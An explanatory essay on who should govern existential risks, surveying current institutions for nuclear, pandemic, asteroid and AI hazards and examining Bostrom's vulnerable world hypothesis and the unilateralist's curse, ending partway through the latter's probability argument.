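# Global, national or local: who should govern existential risks?

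## What it means to govern an existential risk at one level or another

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An asteroid ten kilometres across, on course for Earth, would pose one. The definition also covers disasters that leave people alive. *Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project report by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that Finland's foreign ministry funded, includes a catastrophe whose survivors could never rebuild society. It lists worldwide totalitarian rule among the leading dangers, along with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence.

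A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm that humanity might well survive, such as a regional nuclear war. Some climate models suggest that 100 warheads could put two billion people at risk of starvation, though Farquhar and colleagues think that figure may be too pessimistic and that a war of this size would be unlikely to end in extinction. Researchers have not agreed on how much harm counts as a global catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a Cambridge review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, sets the threshold at the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population. Covid-19, with 7 to 20 million deaths, fell far short of that, as did the influenza of 1918, which even on the highest estimate killed 5.4 per cent of the people then alive. With very few past cases to learn from, people who argue about how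 to govern such risks have to reason mostly from smaller disasters.

Writers on existential risk disagree about who should have the authority to govern it. Some accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a vulnerable world needs global governance. Others fear a single global authority more than the risks it would manage, or would rather divide authority among many bodies.

### Why states underspend on shared protection

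In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. A laboratory that skimps on safety keeps the savings but puts strangers at risk. A country that tracks asteroids also protects people who didn't pay for its telescopes. When a benefit reaches people in all countries and nobody can exclude any of them, it is a global public good. The eradication of smallpox is an example. When the campaign began, the disease was killing over a million people a year, almost all in poor countries, but rich countries gained too, because they could stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine.

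Such goods are hard to fund. Suppose a safety measure costs one country $10 billion and spares the world $100 billion in expected losses. If that country has 4 per cent of the total at stake, it gets back $4 billion. Its finance ministry then has a sound reason to reject the measure, even though the world would gain ten times what it cost, and to hope that another country will pay instead. Economists call this free riding. Within a state, the government gets round it by taxing everybody. A commentary in Resources, written just after the Bali climate conference of 2007, points out that no government exists to tax the world's states. A state also has to consent to a treaty before the treaty binds it, so a free rider can stay out.

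The temptation to let other countries pay is weaker for some risks than for others. For example, a single country would have reason enough to deflect an asteroid at its own expense. Moving authority to a higher level of government would fix only part of the underspending, because most of the people who stand to gain from humanity's survival are not yet born and cannot vote in any country. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as free riding across time, and they warn that it would remain a problem even if states cooperated well. Even a world parliament, elected by people alive today, would be tempted to leave the spending to its successors.

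A higher level of government would also do little to change how people think about large numbers. The Global Priorities Project cites a 1992 study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. If voters and ministers treat human lives in the same way, they will undervalue protection against extinction at every level of government. The case for moving authority upward therefore has to rest mainly on free riding between countries.

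### How far authority reaches, and how many bodies hold it

People who call for "global" governance often treat two questions as one. The first is about reach, or whether an authority covers a town, a country, a group of states or the whole world. The second is about number, or whether one body decides or many do. Political scientists call an arrangement polycentric when many partly independent authorities have overlapping responsibilities. Zelli and van Asselt (2013), in *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance*, note that much of the scholarly debate on the environment is about the second question, whether a centralised or a polycentric arrangement works better. Both sides of that debate can assume worldwide reach.

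The answers combine freely, as four existing arrangements illustrate.

| | One body decides | Several bodies decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National reach | A nuclear-armed government decides whether to release its own weapons | In the United States, NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency jointly rehearse the response to an asteroid |
| Global reach | The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak counts as an international emergency | Several treaties, agencies and groups of states share the control of nuclear weapons |

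Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a risk governed globally but not centrally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, commits them to disarm, and forbids other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly every country belongs, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites, and the UN Security Council handles enforcement. Five regional treaties have created nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia, which together cover the entire southern hemisphere. The United States and Russia capped their arsenals, well over 90 per cent of the world's total, through treaties with each other. In 2017, another group of states, impatient with these arrangements, wrote a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright.

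No single body runs the network, yet its rules apply almost everywhere. They are not enforced evenly, though. Sundaram and Mani point out that the Security Council has enforced only the ban on new nuclear states, not the duty to disarm. The five states that owe that duty are the Council's five veto holders.

### Global governance, world government and the singleton

Global governance is the loosest of three terms that writers on this subject sometimes use interchangeably. It covers the rules and institutions that settle problems between states, with or without a world government. Benedict (2015), in *Global Governance*, includes norms and informal mechanisms as well as formal agreements. *Our Global Neighborhood*, the 1995 report of the Commission on Global Governance, also counts citizens' movements and other non-governmental organisations among the participants. Much of it already exists.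 Koenig-Archibugi (2019), in *Global Governance*, gives ozone depletion, the spread of financial crises and the prohibition of certain weapons as examples of problems that countries manage without anything like a state's chain of command.

A world government would be a single political authority able to compel every state and person on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *World Government* (2006) lists the minimum features identified by the international lawyer Richard Falk: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. No such government exists, and Falk thought humane governance was both more likely and better without one. By contrast, the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, whom the entry also discusses, uses "global governance"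 to mean collective regulation "without coercion".

The third term, "singleton", is more abstract. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code could be one, if everybody adopted it and its followers could detect and punish defectors, so the "agency" need not be an office with staff.

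A singleton can therefore exist without a world government. A world government can also fail to be a singleton. On Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would fall short if independent space colonies lay within reach, and presumably also if a rebellious province could overthrow it. Bostrom allows that a singleton could contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal state does. The number of governing bodies then depends on whether those groups decide in their own right or only by permission of the body above them. Bostrom claims that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and he says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

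### The work of governing a risk

Governing a risk involves several jobs: researching how the danger works and how likely it is, making rules, monitoring whether people follow them and whether the danger is growing, enforcing the rules, and responding when prevention fails. Scholars sometimes divide the work more finely. In a 2023 survey of proposals for international AI institutions, Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos identified seven functions, including building political consensus and distributing the benefits of a technology.

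These jobs can be done at different levels, and in practice they usually are. For pandemics, more than 800 centres in 80 countries support the WHO's programmes with research and expertise. The International Health Regulations set legally binding international rules. National governments must notify the WHO of a dangerous outbreak, and its Director-General then decides whether to declare an emergency. The declaration brings recommendations that states don't have to follow. There is hardly any enforcement. Outside evaluations of a country's readiness are voluntary, and many countries applied the regulations only in part or ignored them. During Covid-19, national and local governments responded more or less independently of one another. Airlines also stopped flying to certain countries, in effect imposing travel bans that no public authority had ordered.

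Monitoring asteroids is an international effort, but very few states have the capacity to deflect one. An international warning network with more than 70 signatories watches for objects on a dangerous course. When the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1 per cent, the network shared information with governments and organised further observations, which ruled out the impact. A separate advisory group for states with space agencies considers how to deflect an asteroid, but NASA carried out the first successful deflection test, in 2022.

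The claim that pandemics or asteroids "should be governed globally" is vague unless it specifies which parts of governance should be global. A person could consistently want worldwide monitoring with national enforcement, or worldwide rules with local emergency planning.

### Who governs these risks today

The most thorough map of the existing institutions is Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, although its facts date from about 2019. They went through the dangers one at a time and recorded for each its "regime complex", meaning the constellation of institutions that deal with the same international problem. Their findings for the main known hazards come down to this:

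| Hazard | Main arrangements around 2019 | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, international inspectors, the Security Council | Arsenals still large enough for a nuclear winter; very little planning for the aftermath |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | The WHO, the animal-health and food agencies, a convention against biological weapons | No inspections for biological weapons; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
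| Climate change | The UN climate convention, the Paris Agreement and many smaller initiatives | Weak compliance; no mechanism for tipping points or extreme warming |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight) | A non-binding moratorium under the biodiversity convention | Almost no binding law on research or use |
| Asteroids | Space agencies and expert networks with links to a UN committee | Little preparation for an actual impact |
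| Super-volcanoes | Networks of observatories and scientists | No global body with a mandate; patchy monitoring |
| Advanced AI | Self-regulation by companies, work by expert groups | No direct international law |

Dangers do not get attention in proportion to how often they occur. Rhodes and Kemp put the frequency of super-volcanic eruptions at about one in 17,000 years and that of globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at one in several hundred thousand, yet the arrangements for dealing with asteroids are much better. Estimates for eruptions vary widely (the Global Priorities Project gives one every 30,000 to 130,000 years), but eruptions are still the more frequent of the two. The difference in attention may be partly because space agencies can hope to deflect an asteroid, while nobody knows how to stop an eruption. That does not justify neglecting food reserves and other preparations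 for an eruption.

A comparison of two weapons treaties suggests that money and powers matter too, alongside reach and number. The chemical and biological weapons conventions are both international bans. The chemical one has an organisation with around 500 staff, a budget of about €70 million a year and its own inspectors, while the biological one had a support unit of three people and no means of verification. A new authority at a higher level could easily lack money and powers too.

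Rhodes and Kemp's broadest complaint is about the gaps in governance between hazards. They found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks, or even to foresee them. The UN's disaster-risk office came closest, but it concentrated on much smaller natural hazards. A 2012 proposal for a UN ombudsman for future generations failed.

By May 2025, when Sundaram and Mani published their review, the governance of individual hazards had changed, but authorities still dealt with each one separately. Asteroid defence had gained a deflection test and practice with a real alarm. Governments had just finished negotiating the text of a pandemic agreement, after more than three years. Nuclear arms control had weakened. The United States and Russia had abandoned most of their mutual treaties, and only New START, due to expire in February 2026, still capped their arsenals.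 Proposals for governing AI had multiplied, but the gap in its governance remained. Some institutions may not have recognised that a danger in their care could grow to a catastrophic scale. The state is largely responsible for dealing with smaller disasters, but Sundaram and Mani found it almost impossible to say with certainty whose duty it would be to act in the largest ones.

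## Bostrom's argument that a vulnerable world needs global governance

The best-known argument for much stronger global governance concerns hazards that nobody has discovered yet, whereas today's institutions deal with those already recognised. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some future invention could make the ruin of civilisation almost certain if the world is still governed as it is now. In his view, general protection against such inventions would require far more effective policing within states and cooperation between them.

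### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy. Balls cannot be put back, because nobody knows how to un-invent a technology. His earlier paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) had already used the image, describing a black ball as something easy to do that causes enormous harm and that no feasible defence can stop.

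Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of good luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard did not know that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he had convinced the US government, it would have had to shut university physics departments without giving a reason. Some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason, and physicists abroad would have discovered the method.

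In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a government might have won enough political support after the first few cities were destroyed to confiscate batteries and glass, using police raids on homes, paid informers and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns once the survivors relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

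The story does not show that the urn holds a black ball, but it is a reason not to give governments all the credit for what happened, since physics makes a bomb difficult to build.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which is the present one, has three features:

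- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all when vital security interests are at stake.
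- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The anarchy Bostrom describes exists within states as well as between them. Even well-run states do not prevent every murder. That is tolerable as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Even the Great Depression probably cut world output by no more than 15 per cent, and the world economy soon recovered most of the loss.

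Devastation in this sense would be a global catastrophe, though often not an existential one. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, but he deliberately sets the threshold lower. Even people who dislike surveillance or value national sovereignty would presumably give up some privacy and sovereignty to prevent disasters well short of extinction. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also makes the argument harder to apply to existential risk, because humanity could recover from many of the disasters that meet it. Humanity might not recover from a bad world authority, and Bostrom warned in 2012 that monitoring the whole world's population without adequate safeguards would create serious existential risks of its own. Readers who want to weigh existential risks on both sides need the stricter version, which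 is harder to support.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. "Easy nukes" is the standard example. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, and they would not need to coordinate.

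The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If the same five could make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already sought both nuclear and biological weapons.

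In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. During the Cold War, that incentive was kept in check because neither superpower could expect to find and sink all of the other's missile submarines, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. "Safe first strike" is a version of the Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, warheads are fragile enough for one explosion to destroy many others, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time. Whoever fired first would survive more or less unharmed, or would at least believe so. Each side, without being mad or malicious, would then have reason to attack merely because it feared that the other was about to. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligent machines could have the same form, if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system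 and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might have faced warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. No single driver or power station would make a noticeable difference, and each would have an ordinary reason to keep emitting.

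Type-0 covers accidents. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases where the world would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had known of a 1 per cent chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere, and had tested anyway for fear of a German bomb. The case would then belong under Type-2a, because rivalry would have led them to take the risk.

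### Why slower technology and better motives would not be enough

Bostrom identifies four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He thinks the first two would help only to a limited extent.

Stopping technological development altogether would require people nearly everywhere to give up inventing, which is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe. A more promising approach is what Bostrom calls differential technological development, in which researchers, funders and regulators slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Delaying a dangerous technology can help even if it is eventually developed, for example by allowing a vaccine to arrive before the pathogen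 or soon after. Bostrom would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce in a small plant, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and detection of secret weapons programmes.

The policy assumes that people can tell something about a ball before they draw it. Bostrom therefore adds to his metaphor that the balls have different textures, which give a clue to their colour. The greater weakness is that any delay eventually ends. If destructive technology keeps its advantage over defensive technology even when both are mature, a world that has delayed the danger by twenty years will still need another solution after that.

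Changing people's motives does surprisingly little to reduce Type-1 risk. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing destroyers a future black ball would require. One would be enough if each could kill everybody, while more than a thousand would be needed if each could kill only a million people. If every order of magnitude for the required number is about equally likely, the risk grows with the logarithm of the number of destroyers. The base-10 logarithm of 8,000 is 3.9 and that of 4,000 is 3.6, so removing half of the 8,000 people mentioned earlier lowers the risk by about 8 per cent.

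Changing people's motives would help more with Type-2a vulnerabilities, because fewer people would have to change. If the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, a safe first strike would be much less alarming. For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person some fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. Doubling altruism would raise the saving needed to 2 per cent, so it would prevent the devastation only if the actual saving fell in the narrow range between those two figures.

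More specific measures have gaps too. Secrecy cannot prevent independent rediscovery, controls on materials fail when the ingredients are already common household items, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom still sees value in such measures. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Stricter screening of laboratory staff could delay the first misuse of a dangerous technique by some years.

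Bostrom's argument here depends heavily on the demand for a general solution. Each measure in this group works against some imaginable dangerous technologies but not all. A government that wanted to reduce the total risk as cheaply as possible could do a lot with partial measures, and Bostrom concedes in his conclusion that it might be prudent to begin with them.

### Policing within states and governance between them

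Bostrom's remaining option is to close two governance gaps, one inside states and one between them. His analysis implies that different vulnerabilities need different remedies.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing within states | Global governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Essential, because punishment comes too late | Also essential if any state declines to police |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Of doubtful help, and could make wars worse | Essential, because the states are the danger |
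| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Usually unnecessary, since states can penalise polluters afterwards | Essential if states would otherwise free-ride |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | Little direct help | Useful only if somebody notices the danger in time |

The scheme is weakest in the bottom row, because even a perfectly coordinated world would, by definition, have run the fatal experiment. Bostrom claims only that the two capacities together would stabilise most vulnerabilities.

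Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and alerts an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" to anything suspicious. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a police unit or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people monitor the officers. Bostrom deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name. If the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, he calculates, the system could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and savings on ordinary crime would plausibly pay for it.

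Domestic policing cannot stop a government from launching a first strike. An authority above the states would have to forbid it, and Bostrom suggests two ways to do this. States could dismantle all their nuclear weapons under inspections as intrusive as necessary, or the global authority could keep its own arsenal in case a state broke the agreement.

The case that needs both remedies is a biological weapon so powerful that a single misuse could kill billions. Every state would have to prevent misuse with almost perfect reliability, since a plotter needs only one safe place to work. Bostrom writes that it would be unacceptable for even one state to omit the necessary safeguards, whether continuous surveillance or an equally effective method. This holds even if the state refuses because its constitution protects privacy or because it highly values personal freedom. He compares such a state,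 however admirable in other respects, to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists, though it would put everyone else in far greater danger. This conclusion, the most demanding in the paper, would allow the rest of the world to override a free country's democratic choice about its own citizens. It applies only if the weapon exists and no less intrusive method is good enough.

Other risks require much less. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom observed that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids for the whole world, while managing the climate might require the agreement of an overwhelming majority of industrial and industrialising countries. Giving up a dangerous line of research might require every state, because a single state that continued could cancel the benefit. He suggested that only "some future dangers" might require each state to monitor every significant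 group or individual on its territory.

Bostrom's essay on the singleton adds coordination problems that have little to do with weapons, such as a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up resources that everybody could have used. He also predicts that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He extrapolates from the move from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war, so another catastrophe could speed up the process. The trend is weak evidence, because its latest steps have left states in command of their own armies, a power that a singleton would have to take from them.

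### Why the institutions would have to come first

Bostrom doubts that the world can wait for a black ball to appear and then rely on frightened governments to build the institutions they need. His main historical evidence is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility but achieved only limited disarmament.

He also argues that international agreement could come too slowly. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it, win over opponents at home and put it into effect. One reluctant country can delay an agreement for decades, and by the time it joins, another may have changed its mind. Protection could be needed much sooner after a danger becomes obvious. It could even be needed before then, if some people deny the danger until it is too late or if nobody can explain it publicly without revealing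 how to cause it. For an easy biological weapon, the warning might last only hours or days, for example if a laboratory publishes a result and a blogger works out how to misuse it.

Bostrom therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that being able to switch it on is itself a risk. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system reveals anything. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

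The timing argument is more convincing for cooperation between states than for surveillance. Inspectorates and procedures for settling disputes are useful against many different threats, and they take years to set up. But the operators of a surveillance system have to know what to look for. Bostrom says that its feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from harmless activity. Nobody can answer those questions about a weapon that does not exist yet, though a system that recorded everything could be used to look for new signs as soon as somebody identified them.

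In his 2012 paper, however, Bostrom warned that poor imitations of foresight about existential risks could backfire. He argued that these risks call for foresight because humanity gets no chance to learn from the first failure, but that few institutions can manage it. Politicians could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or an oppressive security bureaucracy, and the total risk might rise.

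### How much the argument claims

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed alongside others, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He lists dangers of such powers only briefly and gives no overall verdict. His stated conclusion is therefore more limited than the case for a panopticon or world government that people often take him to be making.

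An inequality that he does not write down himself makes the structure of the choice clearer. Building the new institutions is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the hypothesis is true, *q* is the share of the resulting danger that the institutions would remove, *L* is the loss from devastation, and *C* is everything the institutions cost, including the new dangers they bring. The claim about proportionality concerns *p*. The paper says much less about how large *q* would be for any institution that people could actually build, and it deliberately leaves most of *C* to others.

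The argument also supports only a narrow capacity, the ability to settle disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unresolved. A global body with this capacity could prevent war between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control the development of potential black balls and manage the very worst environmental problems. It would not need any say over trade, migration or taxes, so it would fall short of a singleton, which on Bostrom's definition controls taxation and the allocation of territory.

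The capacity would not have to be fully legitimate either. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this as one of two ways explosive technological growth could produce a global government. A country or coalition could come to outweigh the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger institutions to manage the growth. The vulnerable world argument gives no reason to prefer agreement to domination, so the case for a democratic world body needs other premises.

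### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of the paper in November 2018, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, although many people in the technology industry were saying so at the time. He later added remarks by Kevin Kelly and Anders Sandberg. Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found a steep historical rise up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, a nuclear weapon was about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

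Bostrom can answer that he never asserted a trend. In the easy-nukes story the danger arrives in a single step, and a graph of earlier weapons would have given no warning of it. That is a fair reply, but without a trend, any estimate of the probability of a Type-1 black ball rests almost entirely on imagination. Hanson's point concerns small actors, so it weakens only the case for intense policing. The case for global governance rests mainly on what states can do, and nobody disputes that their destructive power has grown. The world's nuclear arsenals went from nothing to about 70,000 warheads in four decades.

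The enormous number of inventions that have done no such harm is another reason for optimism, but a weaker one than it seems. Suppose people have drawn 500 million balls and survived them all. If one ball in 500 million were black, there would still have been a 37 per cent chance of drawing none, so nobody could rule out that rate. The same rate would mean a 63 per cent chance of a black ball among the next 500 million. New inventions may also differ in kind from old ones. Bostrom argued in 2012 that most existential risk comes from technologies that humanity has no record of surviving. Some people have looked for evidence in the lack of alien visitors instead. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the hypothesis with a passage from 1978 in which the astronomer Carl Sagan considers why none have come. One possible answer is that technical civilisations always destroy themselves, but Sagan thought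 it premature to despair.

Some critics doubt that many people have the motives that a Type-1 vulnerability requires. Most terrorists want something that the end of civilisation would deny them, so governments can deter them or bargain with them. The few people who want destruction for its own sake tend to be isolated and less capable. Those limits would matter a great deal if using a black ball required money and teamwork, but much less if one person could use it alone at home.

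Hanson's broader worry is that "bad cases make bad law". Some unlikely but extreme scenarios count in favour of more governance and others count against it, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He thinks that anyone who looks for neglected benefits of governance should also look for neglected drawbacks. Bostrom answers that he left the drawbacks out because they were already well known, but Hanson disagrees that they were. In the inequality's terms, we cannot settle what to do by estimating *p* and *L* without a comparable effort to estimate *C*.

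### Could protection arrive in time?

Defences against a dangerous technology are a possible alternative to surveillance. Cheap vaccines, good masks and clean indoor air, for example, could protect people from an engineered pathogen. If every black ball has an antidote of this kind, broader and faster research might even be the safer course. When an urn holds only one black ball and its antidote, drawing one ball at a time gives an even chance of getting the black ball first. Drawing both together removes the risk of having the black ball without its antidote.

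Bostrom can accept part of this. In his terms, a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, and a pathogen that ordinary masks could stop would not be a black ball. The disagreement is over whether protection always exists and whether it comes soon enough. Even after an antidote is discovered, it still has to be deployed. An attacker has to release a pathogen only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. For nuclear explosions there may never be an affordable defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes a pessimistic view of "defensive acceleration", the strategy of relying on faster progress in protective technology, because it would have to work in every relevant domain. Faster research in general shortens the wait for an antidote, but it has the further drawback that negotiations between governments do not speed up to match.

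The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a different proposal in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random and then tries to manage the results. Ćirković would rather look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. Researchers would chart which technologies lead to which others, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reached them. A driver sees a broken-down car as a hopeless tangle of thousands of parts, he says, but a mechanic with a good mental map can fix it. He points to existing forecasting methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulation, and he puts the burden of proof on those who call the task impossible.

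Ćirković offers this as an addition to Bostrom's framework and grants that it could count as a form of risk assessment. Bostrom's replies follow from his view that such assessment lowers the risk only if it leads to some other measure, and can raise the risk by telling people where the dangers lie. A published chart of black balls would greatly interest the apocalyptic residual. Even with the chart, every country with the relevant skills would have to stay off the dangerous branches. A good chart would help target global restraint and perhaps make it cheaper, but some authority or agreement would still have to secure that restraint.

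### Would the new powers do their job?

Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, the solution to the first-strike problem "becomes trivial": forbid every state to use the technology destructively. Critics reply that an authority with the power to do something useful may still not do it. Governments already have the authority to stop subsidising fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but many continue because well-organised groups benefit. A world authority would have lobbies too. Bostrom can reply that he claims only that the capacity is necessary, and that "effective" excludes an authority that fails to act. That defence is sound, but it makes the solution trivial by definition. He does not try to estimate how likely a real institution is to be effective, which is the practical question.

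Policing raises a similar doubt about reliability. If a surveillance system caught 99.9 per cent of the 8,000 potential destroyers, eight would still get through. If each could destroy one city, the world would suffer terribly but civilisation would survive. If each could release a pathogen that kills billions, the system would have failed. The panopticon would therefore help most against weapons of middling power, and least in the case that Bostrom uses to argue that no state may opt out. False alarms would also be a burden, since a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8 million people, a thousand for every real plotter. The burden would be lighter because an alarm in the panopticon leads first to a question from an officer. Bostrom also expects that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent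 people for each plotter.

Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism drives a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual to extremism. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If the policing of dangerous technology slid towards totalitarian rule, it could radicalise more people, whose threat would then justify more policing. A novel is not evidence that this happens on a scale that matters, and Ćirković calls for research to find out. The damage would be limited because risk rises only with the logarithm of the number of destroyers. If halving their number lowers the risk by about 8 per cent, doubling it raises the risk by about the same amount. A very effective surveillance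 system could outweigh that increase, but a mediocre one might not. Ćirković wants governments to try mapping and deradicalisation before anything like the panopticon, though he accepts that something like it could be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world.

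## The argument that many independent deciders make mistakes more likely

When any one of many well-meaning actors can do something alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, so the group does harmful things too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They introduce it with an imagined case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Each government studies the idea separately and wants whatever is best for humanity. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth decides that the benefits are greater and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

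The vulnerable world hypothesis relies heavily on malicious actors, but this argument assumes neither malice nor selfishness. Even if all twenty governments were honest and public-spirited, their occasional errors of judgement would still put the world at risk. If the argument is sound, it counts against leaving a dangerous decision to many separate authorities.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

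The curse follows from a short piece of probability. Let *V* be the true value of the act to the world, which is negative if the act is harmful. Nobody knows *V*. Each actor makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. An actor therefore carries out a harmful act only when the error is large enough to turn a negative value into a positive estimate. Call the probability of such an error *p*. Each actor refrains with probability 1 − *p* and, if the errors are independent, all *N* actors refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^N. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is what remains:

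*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

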